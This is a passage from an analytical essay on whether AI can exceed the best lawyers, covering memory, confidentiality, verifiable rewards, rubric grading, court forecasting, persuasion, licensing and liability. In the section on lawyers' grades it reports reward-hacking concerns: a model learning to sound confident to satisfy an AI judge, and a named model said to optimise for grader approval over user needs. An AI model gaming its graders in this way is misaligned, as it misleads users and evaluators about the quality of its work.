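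The agent showed no sign of improving as it went along, but later assignments also have more criteria, which could hide some learning. The test did not include a run with the memory wiped between tasks, which would have separated the two effects. It did show that results depend a good deal on the software around the model. Six models averaged 28 per cent in one agent program and 17 per cent in another, with the same assignments and two attempts at each. Some of that gap may be due to how the programs store and reuse experience. If so, developers could improve AI's memory without changing the models.

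Google's Nested Learning method changes the model itself, updating some parts quickly and others slowly so that new material doesn't have to overwrite old. Goodhart thought this reduced forgetting but didn't solve it. On the published evidence, Patel's prediction looks more accurate than Douglas's, which seems too optimistic.

New models partly make up for existing models' failure to learn from their mistakes. A firm using GPT-6 Astra could switch to GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later and get roughly twice as many of Harvey's assignments done. The newer model would be better at drafting a lease, but it would have no more information about the landlord than its predecessor had.

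### Context that nobody writes down

Some of what a lawyer needs to know is never written down in a file. For example, a finance director may say by phone that the board will accept a bad settlement to avoid a public trial, a judge may dislike long skeleton arguments, or an opponent may always make a better offer on the last Friday before a hearing. Even a model with a perfect memory cannot use this information unless somebody provides it.

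Some unwritten context can be put in writing, however. A firm can transcribe its calls, although a client who knows that a machine is listening may say less. AI may end up ahead of barristers in understanding judges, because it could read every judgment a judge has written and every transcript of their hearings, while a barrister relies on a handful of appearances and some gossip. A client's tolerance for risk is harder to infer from documents, because past contracts show what the client accepted but not what it would have refused.

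Some facts are not written down because nobody has asked for them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that a lawyer's work includes collecting the right facts, emphasising them and noticing when an answer ignores them. Tests that supply all the facts in the prompt leave this out, and Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that their test also excludes client counselling, negotiation and strategy. Zuo and colleagues have begun to test fact-gathering with simulated clients who vary in how much law they understand, how willingly they disclose information, how calm they are and how clearly they tell a story, so an agent has to draw the facts out of them.

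Unwritten context gives partners a bigger advantage over AI than it gives juniors. A first-year associate has not met the client's finance director or appeared before the judge, and learns about both from a supervisor, who could tell an AI the same things in a few sentences. But the associate will still remember them next year without anyone maintaining a file of notes, and will have learned more by then.

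### Confidentiality and shared lessons

The most ambitious part of premise 4 is that when one copy learns a lesson, all the others can have it at once. In a law firm, professional duties limit this sharing. Lawyers must keep each client's information confidential, generally even after the work has ended, and may not use it against that client. If one copy negotiates for a supermarket and learns the highest rent the supermarket will pay, a second copy acting for a landlord must not have that figure.

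Human lawyers have the same duty and still learn from experience. They may use general skills gained working for one client to help another, but not the first client's secrets. Chen and colleagues' agent similarly saves guidance about methods and leaves out the facts of the case. A note to check the guarantor's address before filing is easy to classify as guidance about methods, but a note that supermarkets usually give way on rent in the third round of talks is much harder to classify if the firm has acted for only two supermarkets.

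One advantage of AI over human lawyers is that a firm can give each client a separate copy, with its own notes and documents, and delete them when the matter ends. A partner who moves from one client to its rival cannot forget what the first client said, so firms rely on the partner's discretion and on barriers between teams. But a firm that separates its AI copies gives up their shared learning, at least for anything sensitive, because professional rules require it to keep each client's secrets.

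This may shift the advantage towards clients. A company's own legal department has only one client, so it can give an AI every contract, dispute and board paper the company has ever produced, subject to its promises to others. Wingens believes that firms will keep an edge through a "golden source" of precedent, a curated store of their best documents with tools that highlight typical deal terms and litigation strategies. A firm has seen more deals than any single client, but its store comes from client work, so the store's value depends on how much remains once the firm has removed what it must keep secret.

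### When the lawyer uses the AI too

Itami's prediction was about the best lawyers "not using AI", and he did not expect that comparison to last. He expected machines to beat people at research and writing, with human "superlawyers" guiding them. A lawyer who uses AI gets its breadth and reading speed, can run many copies of it, and can add what the client said on the telephone. On quality alone, the advantages in premise 4 therefore mainly put lawyers who use AI ahead of those who don't, and do little to put AI ahead of the profession.

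Speed is different, because a person slows the process down. If AI does a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as a lawyer, while the lawyer does the rest at the usual pace, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* / *s*)

If AI does 80 per cent of the work at 100 times human speed, the job gets done 4.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only make it 5 times as fast, because the lawyer's 20 per cent takes as long as before. Wingens reports a real case of about this size, in which his firm used AI to cut the expected cost of a project by roughly 70 per cent even though its hourly rates had risen. An AI working alone would not be limited by a lawyer's speed, so it has a clear advantage when the client needs an answer within minutes or the work is worth too little to justify a lawyer's time.

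A lawyer's involvement does not always improve the result, either. In the February interview, Patel mentioned a 2025 study in which experienced software developers worked on projects they already knew. They felt more productive with AI but got about 20 per cent less done. Tools have improved since then, but a partner who knows a client well is in a similar position and could lose time correcting drafts that lack that knowledge.

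The lawyer's contribution also depends on knowing something the AI does not, and the client usually knows best how much risk they will accept. Wingens accepts that clients will have the same legal AI tools as his firm and will use them to bring routine work in-house. An experienced general counsel can tell an AI what the board will tolerate, but a tenant facing eviction for the first time may not know which facts matter and may need help from a person or an AI to identify them.

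## Whether AI can learn to exceed lawyers where answers cannot be checked

Breadth, speed and the ability to run many copies let a model do more with the skill it already has. To beat the best tax counsel on a hard point of tax law, it would also need more skill than most of the lawyers whose writing it learned from. The methods that have helped AI surpass human experts in other fields require a reliable way to check answers, which law mostly lacks.

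### Learning by imitation

A language model first learns by predicting text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

*L* = −log *q*(*w*)

where *q*(*w*) is the probability it gave to the word the writer actually used. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match what writers do. Being right earns nothing extra. If half the published notes on a topic repeat the same mistake, the model with the lowest loss will give that mistake a probability of a half.

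Imitation can still produce work that is better than most of its sources, because different people make different mistakes. Suppose nine lawyers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right 99.4 per cent of the time, so a model that always gave the most common answer would beat every one of them. Real lawyers' errors are not fully independent, since they read the same textbooks. More importantly, a majority vote cannot produce an argument that none of the nine has thought of, and clients pay leading counsel largely for such arguments.

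### Learning from a result that a machine can check

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an answer that can be checked mechanically, such as a proof or a program's test. Suppose a model attempts the same problem eight times and the checker accepts two attempts. A simple form of reinforcement learning gives each attempt *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*

where *R*ᵢ is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, and *R̄* is the average over all eight. The two successes score 0.75 and the six failures −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that are hard but not hopeless. No human solution enters the calculation, so human ability sets no limit on what the model can learn.

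Go shows how far this can lead. DeepMind's original AlphaGo began by imitating the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started from random play, searched ahead before each move, and learned to predict both the moves its search would select and the winner. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Self-play gave it an opponent of about its own strength at every stage, and the rules of Go determined who had won.

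Developers can already arrange self-play in law, as in the simulated lawsuits that Zuo and colleagues built. But the model playing the judge decides who wins those lawsuits. If it favors long submissions, practicing on many cases will teach the agents to write long ones.

### Mathematics as the precedent

In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes said that the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million reward each, were "totally inaccessible to computers". Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* quotes the remark and reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of them, on the equations that govern fluid motion.

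Progress up to that point had been very fast. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier and roughly matched the best school students in competitions in 2025. From May 2026 they began to answer questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

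The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after checking four things:

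1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of those programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Only the first check relied on human judgement, because someone had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Most legal questions would fail at that stage. An English lawyer may have to advise whether a clause that stops an employee joining a competitor is reasonable, and nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable" that a computer could apply.

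AI also went beyond the person it worked with on the proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances that exceeded his command of some of the mathematics.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel had doubted that AI would soon replace white-collar workers, because it could not learn on the job, but he changed his forecast largely because of these results. Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, extends the results in mathematics to law only indirectly, through AI research. Mathematics shows that AI can now solve well-defined problems by combining great persistence with knowledge of many fields. AI research, he argues, consists largely of such problems, because a developer can measure whether a change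 makes training more efficient or a model smarter. He therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI would then make so much progress in a single year that, by 2030, it would equal the best experts in every field.

If Patel is right, a better way of learning discovered in a field where answers can be checked would also improve AI at legal work, even where legal answers cannot be checked.

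Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research, where developers want methods that work and care little for theory. This answers the objection well for AI research but not for law, where deciding which question to ask is a large part of advising a client.

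The weakest step in the argument is from AI research to every other field. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He expects the gains to spread because methods of learning are general. For example, developers first built reasoning models using school mathematics and simple coding, and the same models are now useful in many other fields. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel proposed general measures in reply, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. A model that learned new games as fast as a person might well learn a new client's habits faster too, but nobody has yet built such a model.

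Patel's own record gives some reason for caution. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview from before he changed his mind, Patel recalled once asking whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, had predicted that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel conceded that Sanderson was right.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

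In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their evidence comes from asking AI agents to do open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. If a large part of even AI research is hard to check, both Patel's route to law and the direct one become slower.

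AI can improve rapidly at two kinds of task even as the gap between its performance on them grows. If it improves tenfold a year at proofs and twofold at legal advice, the gap widens while AI still gains on lawyers. The growing gap is therefore a reason not to apply the pace of progress in mathematics to law, but it does not show that AI will stop short of the best lawyers.

In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why students who excel at mathematics usually learn other difficult jobs well. They may have a few general tricks for learning, in which case an AI that acquires those tricks through mathematics should also learn law easily. Or their brains may be better at absorbing the large stock of particular methods that everyone inherits. Hanson thinks the second explanation is more likely, which would mean developers have to put a great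 deal of effort into each field separately. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5 per cent on Harvey's assignments despite its strength elsewhere, which fits Hanson's view better than Patel's.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises Amodei's argument that abilities learned on verifiable tasks carry over to ones that cannot be verified. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, though he thinks models do less well outside the tasks they trained on. He adds that more tasks are verifiable than one might expect, once someone divides them into parts.

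Plenty of legal work does divide this way. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, that a quotation matches the judgment, that a contract uses each defined term consistently and that a limitation period ends on the stated date. Developers could probably train AI to get all of these right more often than any lawyer. But that would not guarantee better briefs, because a brief can pass every such check and still rest on the wrong argument.

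### Lawyers' grades as a substitute

When no program can check the whole answer, developers can train a model on grades. Lawyers write a rubric, another model grades each attempt against it, and the grades serve as the reward. Further training on legal work has improved models' performance, as with GLM 4.7 on APEX-Agents and Kimi K3 on Harvey's private tasks.

The grades are less certain than a proof checker's verdict. To test their AI judge, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys mark 341 rubric items from 45 answers to 15 questions. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4 per cent of the items, which implies that all three agreed on about three-quarters and split two to one on the rest. The paper's text, however, describes the same figure as agreement with the majority, which would mean they split on about half. Two people who each passed 68 per cent of the items at random would have agreed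 on 56 per cent, so the attorneys were clearly applying a shared standard, though a loose one.

The conditions also favoured agreement. Drozdov and colleagues included only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and the graders were given the criteria. They judged whether an answer stated a given rule, not whether the rule was good law or the advice was wise. Lawyers would probably agree less often about how hard to push in a negotiation.

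Disagreement on this scale slows training but does not prevent it. Measured against the attorneys' majority view, the AI judge passed about 90 per cent of the items that should have passed and 17 per cent of those that should have failed. When a model learns to satisfy a criterion it used to miss, its chance of passing therefore rises by about 72 percentage points instead of 100. The reward is weaker than in mathematics, but it still favours answers that meet the criteria.

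Errors that follow a pattern do more harm, because a model can learn the pattern during training. If the judge tends to pass any paragraph that sounds confident, the model will learn to sound confident. Mowshowitz complains in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression from use, not a measurement. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's score on Harvey's assignments, which AI judges grade, so human lawyers should check a sample of those results.

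Using several AI judges may not solve this. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the written examinations that Brazil uses to select judges, including exercises in drafting a complete judgment. Four AI judges marked the answers against the official rubrics. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 6.97 out of 10, and the AI judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. Pires and colleagues caution that "agreement is not the same as correctness", since all four AI judges could reward formality or miss the same subtle error of doctrine. When a model answered the questions with the rubric in front of it, the AI judges gave it 9.96, which shows that they recognise what the rubric asks for, but not whether they would recognise a better answer than the examiners had in mind.

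A rubric, like a teacher, limits what a model can learn. The model can learn to satisfy every criterion every time, which would make it more reliable than any lawyer, but it would earn no credit for a brilliant point that the rubric's author did not foresee. Comparing two answers avoids this limit, because people can often recognise better work than they could produce, as the contracts professors did when they preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in a blind comparison. Developers can train a model on such preferences until expert lawyers can no longer tell which of two answers is better. By then the model's work may well be better than the best lawyer's, though how much better is unknown.

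### Predicting what a court will do

Forecasts of court decisions can be checked once the court rules, and a statistical model outperformed legal experts at them long before language models existed. In the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, Ruger and colleagues (2004) compared the experts with a model that used six general features of each case, such as which lower court it came from. For the term that began in October 2002, the model correctly predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse in 75 per cent of cases, and the experts in 59 per cent.

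*A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) extended the idea to almost two centuries of decisions. For each term, its program learned only from information available before the decisions. It predicted 70.2 per cent of case outcomes and 71.9 per cent of individual justices' votes. Over the last hundred years of the data, it had a useful but modest lead of nearly five percentage points over a simple rule based on how often the Court had recently reversed lower courts.

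Unlike those programs, language models can also read the briefs. A fair test uses pending cases, because a model may have read the decisions in old cases during training. The best recent evidence comes from forecasting in general. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that the ten best bots statistically tied with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in spring 2025.

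Forecasters this good would probably also predict court decisions well, particularly compared with litigators, who are overconfident about their own cases. But prediction is only part of good lawyering. The 2002 model could predict that an appeal would probably succeed without providing any reasons to put in the brief. A lawyer is also supposed to improve the client's odds, and a forecast of the result is little help in choosing the arguments that would do so.

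### Persuading people

Persuasion comes closer to the advocate's job, and researchers can measure it easily by asking people their views before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Because AI beat specialists, in one case with money at stake, this is strong evidence that it can exceed people at a skill with no formally correct answer.

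A courtroom differs from those conversations. A judge has professional training, may have to justify the decision in writing, and hears from the other side, whose task is to expose weak points in the argument. An advocate also has a duty not to mislead the court. An AI that persuaded by overstating a precedent might do well in an experiment but get its user into serious trouble in a hearing.

Persuasion can also be bad lawyering outside court. A lawyer who could talk any client into any settlement would be dangerous, because clients need an accurate view of their case. AI may soon be more persuasive than any barrister, which would be valuable in a closing speech or a negotiation but not in an advice letter.

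### Deciding like cases alike

Another possible measure is whether AI applies the law more faithfully than judges do. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided an appeal in a war crimes case where the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision. Sympathy should have made no legal difference, but the rate at which the judges upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, as law students had done in the same experiment, and Posner and Saran could not prompt it to behave like the judges.

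A second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 a problem that 61 federal judges had faced, about which state's law governed a car accident. The materials varied which state's law applied, whether the doctrine was a firm rule or a flexible standard, and which side was more sympathetic. GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

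Pires and colleagues also describe a comparison of the sentences that language models and 123 retired judges gave in two criminal cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. This consistency is attractive to anyone who thinks a sentence should not depend on which judge is available, but the models could all be too harsh.

Whether following the law 100 per cent of the time is better than 52 per cent depends on what judges are for. A flexible standard exists partly so that judges can respond to circumstances the rule-makers did not foresee, and some of the judges' departures may have been deliberate. If real judges follow the law about half the time in cases like this, an AI that assumes they always do will give clients bad forecasts. The strict adherence to the law that makes GPT-5 look like an exceptional judge would therefore make it a poor legal adviser, unless it could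 also anticipate how judges depart from the law.

### Whether there is a right answer to exceed

Those measures conflict because lawyers disagree about what a correct legal answer is. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as only predictions of what the courts will in fact do. On that view, an AI could know the law better than every lawyer by predicting court decisions better. If it were also better at persuading courts, and so at changing what they decide, there would be little else it had to do to be better than every lawyer.

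The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a game with an official scorer. The scorer's ruling is final, but players can still say it was wrong, because the scorer is supposed to apply a rule. Likewise, a supreme court can err, and sometimes admits it by overruling an earlier decision. Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that even hard cases generally have a right answer. To explain how a judge should find it, he imagined Hercules, a judge with the superhuman skill and patience to find the best overall justification for every statute and precedent taken together. If Dworkin is right, "better than every lawyer" has a clear meaning, and Hercules is an example of it.

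But Dworkin's view gives no way to check an AI's answers. Nobody can compare an AI's opinion with that of Hercules, so lawyers would have to judge how good it was, and they may disagree most about the best opinions. In the United States, Justice Harlan dissented alone in 1896 when the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains. The Court adopted much of his position on segregation in 1954. For the 58 years in between, his position would have counted as wrong under a training signal based on court decisions. Science has the same difficulty. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system at first made less accurate predictions than the one it replaced, and that the judgement that led people to stick with it is hard to turn into a training signal.

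Legal reasoning also has to be understandable to the people it is meant to convince. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that even in mathematics a certified answer does not fully solve a problem until people have a proof they can understand and use. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but the Fields medallist James Maynard has noted that no human yet fully understands it. In court, a sound argument would lose if no judge could follow it, which limits how far AI's superiority in legal reasoning could show there. This limit does not apply to predicting a verdict or finding the one inconsistent clause in 10,000 contracts.

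The dispute matters most at the top of the profession. Everyone agrees that citing an overruled case is a mistake and that missing a deadline is worse, so AI can clearly become better than most lawyers by making fewer mistakes. But specialists may disagree about whether AI has written a better legal opinion than the leading specialist, as they already disagree about each other's work.

### Unique facts and uncertain forecasts

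The economist Gary Smith thinks AI will fall well short of this level. In *AI-Lawyers Will Have Fools for Clients*, published in Mind Matters, he imagines a defendant deciding whether to accept a plea bargain. An experienced trial lawyer considers the evidence, the jury, the prosecutor's competence and how the client might come across as a witness, then estimates the chances of each outcome. Smith argues that a language model cannot understand these particulars or form subjective probabilities, and that no amount of training will change this because every case is different.

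The forecasting results are strong evidence against the claim about probabilities. The questions in those contests also concern single events with their own facts, and AI now does about as well on them as professional forecasters. A client deciding on a plea needs an accurate estimate, even if it comes from a model that may not understand the facts in Smith's sense.

Smith's point about the information itself is stronger, because a lawyer who has watched the client grow angry under questioning knows something that may not appear in any document.

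Deciding whether to accept a plea offer may not require a precise estimate of the chance of conviction. If a conviction at trial would mean ten years in prison and the offer is three, a client who wants to minimise the expected time in prison should accept when the chance of conviction exceeds 30 per cent. Two lawyers who put that chance at 50 and 80 per cent will give the same advice. Unique facts matter most when the estimate is close to the threshold, where experienced lawyers are also likely to disagree.

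Human lawyers work under the same uncertainty, and clients rank them anyway, mostly by reputation and the opinion of other lawyers. Results are a poor guide because it would take about 1,500 comparable cases from each of two litigators to show reliably that one wins 60 per cent and the other 55 per cent. At 20 trials a year, that would take 75 years. Demanding proof from results that AI is better than the best KC therefore sets a standard that no KC could meet when compared with another. AI could build such a record much sooner, at least for forecasts. It could estimate the outcomes of 1,500 pending cases in a day, and the courts would decide most of them within a few years.

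## From doing legal tasks better to outpacing the profession

Even if AI built up such a record and it was better than any KC's, lawyers might still have plenty of work. The widest version of the claim, that human lawyers will become unnecessary, depends on licensing rules, courts and insurers as well as on ability. If a firm won't let AI sign a letter today because it worries about mistakes, better AI will change its mind, but not if the firm wants a person to hold responsible.

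### Tasks and jobs

AI can do most of a job's tasks better than people without eliminating the job. *The Hype Cycle Meets Malpractice Law*, the International Center for Law & Economics' reply to Amodei's prediction about entry-level work, calls the gap between doing the tasks better and eliminating the job an "enormous institutional chasm".

Legal practitioners already have views about which tasks they would give to AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people who work in public defence in the United States, representing defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. They saw the most scope for AI in sifting evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in courtroom representation and defence strategy. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), many legal experts said they would not delegate the final writing even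 if AI could produce strong drafts. Better AI may not change that preference, because it is about who should do the work, but paying clients may not share it.

How much work remains for lawyers also depends on demand. If AI takes over a share *a* of the hours that a typical matter requires, and the volume of legal work becomes *D* times what it is now, lawyers' total hours change by a factor of

*N* = (1 − *a*) × *D*

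Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, has predicted that AI will increase the volume of litigation between twofold and fivefold. If AI did 80 per cent of the work, litigators would lose three-fifths of their hours if volume doubled and none if it grew fivefold. But if AI's share of the work, *a*, reached 100 per cent, they would have no hours left however much demand grew. The claim in its widest sense therefore depends on whether anything would keep *a* below 100 per cent once AI was plainly better than lawyers.

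Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give the most detailed account of the possible bottlenecks in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They distinguish legal outputs, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. They argue that three bottlenecks will stop cheaper outputs from automatically leading to cheaper outcomes: rules on who may practise law, opponents who also use AI, and the speed of human decision-makers. Their argument is about what clients pay, so a bottleneck could stop prices from falling without protecting lawyers' jobs.

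### Rules on who may practise law

US states forbid people without a licence to apply the law to another person's circumstances, and doing so is a serious crime in some states. Curl and colleagues give the example of debt collection, where more than 70 per cent of defendants lose because they never respond. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but defendants must decide whether to invoke "laches", a defence based on the claimant's delay. A non-profit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court to protect the volunteers from prosecution. The court granted the request in 2022, but an appeals court overturned the order in September 2025. An AI system that explained the form perfectly could break the same rule, although lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers software.

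Most states also bar non-lawyers from owning law firms or sharing their fees, which makes it harder for a technology company to set up a firm. Arizona and Utah have relaxed these rules. The number of businesses authorised under Arizona's scheme rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. In Utah, the number fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court tightened the conditions, although the responsible office had received only 20 complaints in total. Lawyers and commerce groups had petitioned the courts in both states for limits.

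These rules officially exist to protect the public from bad advice, and that justification weakens as AI improves. Utah's retreat suggests that a good safety record will not be enough on its own to change them, because lawyers have an interest in keeping competitors out. Even so, the rules protect the profession only weakly. They cannot easily prevent someone from asking a chatbot about a debt claim at home, and they do not limit how much AI a licensed lawyer may use, so one lawyer could lawfully take responsibility for work that once needed fifty.

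In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that works much like this. Its AI system helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The client has to approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for what it does. The licence shows that a regulator may accept very little human work per case, provided that somebody is accountable for the result. It isn't evidence that AI can beat a good litigator, because these claims are simple, repetitive and often too small to justify a lawyer's fees.

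### Opponents who also use AI

The outcome of a lawsuit depends partly on which side's lawyers do better, so making both sides more productive may give neither an advantage. Curl and colleagues compare AI with the digitisation of documents, which made searching easier but also gave the parties far more to search. Large American companies' average spending on major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about digitisation is too limited to establish cause and effect.

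A standard economic model of contests shows how the mechanism could work. Suppose the two sides buy amounts *x* and *y* of legal work at a cost of *c* per unit, and the first side wins a prize *V* with probability *x* / (*x* + *y*). It chooses *x* to maximise

*Vx* / (*x* + *y*) − *cx*

If both sides face the same costs, each buys *V* / 4*c* units and therefore spends *V* / 4, regardless of what a unit of legal work costs. In a dispute over $1 million, each side spends $250,000 whether a brief costs $50,000 or $50, because both respond to cheaper briefs by filing more of them. The effect would be weaker in practice, since courts impose page limits and judges lose patience. It would not arise in work without an opponent, such as most wills.

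This bottleneck would remain even if AI were better than every lawyer, and could well get worse. But it would not protect lawyers. In the same model, a side whose legal work costs a tenth as much as its opponent's wins 91 per cent of the time, so a client who insists on slower or more expensive human work risks losing to one who doesn't. The pressure that keeps legal bills high also gives clients a reason to remove lawyers from any part of the work where they no longer help.

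### Judges and clients who read at human speed

If AI makes it cheap to sue, the courts will limit how quickly disputes are resolved. A court that can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 2,000 will have a backlog of 3,000 after three years, so a new claimant will wait three years for a decision. Hiring judges would help, but Arbel calculated that giving the US federal courts the entire national budget for civil legal aid would raise their capacity by at most 30 per cent.

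Overloaded courts may also decide cases badly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that claimants had won in the Los Angeles Superior Court. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of the cases and awarded less in another 10 per cent. The court's lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. If human review is this unreliable when courts are busy, a flood of AI-written claims would make it worse.

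Contracts have a similar limit. AI might draft fifty perfect clauses in a second, but a company's managers still need time to understand what they are agreeing to. They could agree without understanding the terms, as most people do with privacy policies.

Curl and colleagues say that their commitment to human involvement is a value judgement, not a prediction. A society could keep human judges however well AI decided cases, because it thinks only a person should send another person to prison. Keeping human judges would limit how fast cases move, but it would protect judges much more than the lawyers who appear before them. Parties to a commercial dispute might also choose an AI arbitrator to avoid the queue for a human judge. Scholars disagree about whether US law allows this, and one argues that the arbitration statute rules it out by referring to arbitrators as "he or they". Such an obstacle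 would probably not last long if businesses wanted it removed.

### Who answers for a mistake

Clients can sue a lawyer for negligence, usually called malpractice in the United States, and the lawyer's insurer normally pays. Courts have refused to let lawyers blame software. In *Synthetic Counsel and the Hallucination Defence*, Blomfield contrasts two English decisions. In 2023 a tax tribunal accepted that a woman representing herself had not known that the cases she cited were fabricated. In 2025 the High Court said in *Ayinde* that lawyers must verify their authorities independently and that ignorance of an AI system's limitations is no excuse.

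However good AI becomes, somebody will have to compensate clients when it fails, though that need not be a lawyer. A company could accept liability for its AI's advice and insure against claims, and some American academics have proposed letting non-lawyers, including AI systems, offer any legal service outside court on this basis. If the AI made fewer mistakes than lawyers, insuring it might cost less than insuring them. But insurers would have a good reason to hesitate, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A model that misreads a new limitation rule could cause thousands of claims in the same month.

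Liability could eventually give lawyers a reason to use AI. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry did not use them. A court could apply the same reasoning to a lawyer who missed a point that widely available AI would have caught. One of the experts interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* already saw using AI as an ethical obligation to clients.

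### When checking stops being worthwhile

For now, liability requires lawyers to check what AI produces. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), lawyers in New York's courts must understand a tool's limitations, verify its output in proportion to the task, and review and certify a document before filing it. But some output is expensive or even impossible to verify, and lawyers have little evidence about how often a given tool fails. The only area of legal technology the paper names as having enough evidence is software that searches documents for litigation.

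Whether a check is worth paying for depends on four things. Let *q* be the chance that the AI's work contains a serious error, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss it would cause and *R* the cost of the review. Checking pays if

*qdL* > *R*

Suppose a review costs $600, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of serious errors and an error would cost the client $100,000. Checking then pays if more than 1 per cent of the AI's documents contain such an error. For a $30,000 review of a deal where an error would cost $50 million, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, assuming the same catch rate. Today's agents make material errors far more often than that on difficult legal work, so checking is easily worthwhile. As agents improve, checking will stop paying for small matters first and for the largest deals last, if at all.

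The calculation leaves out the errors that reviewers themselves introduce. If they introduce a serious error into a share *i* of documents, checking is worthwhile only when (*qd* − *i*)*L* > *R*. When *q* is very small, even careful reviewers could do more harm than good.

### What a lawyer adds to AI's work

Early experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that law students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

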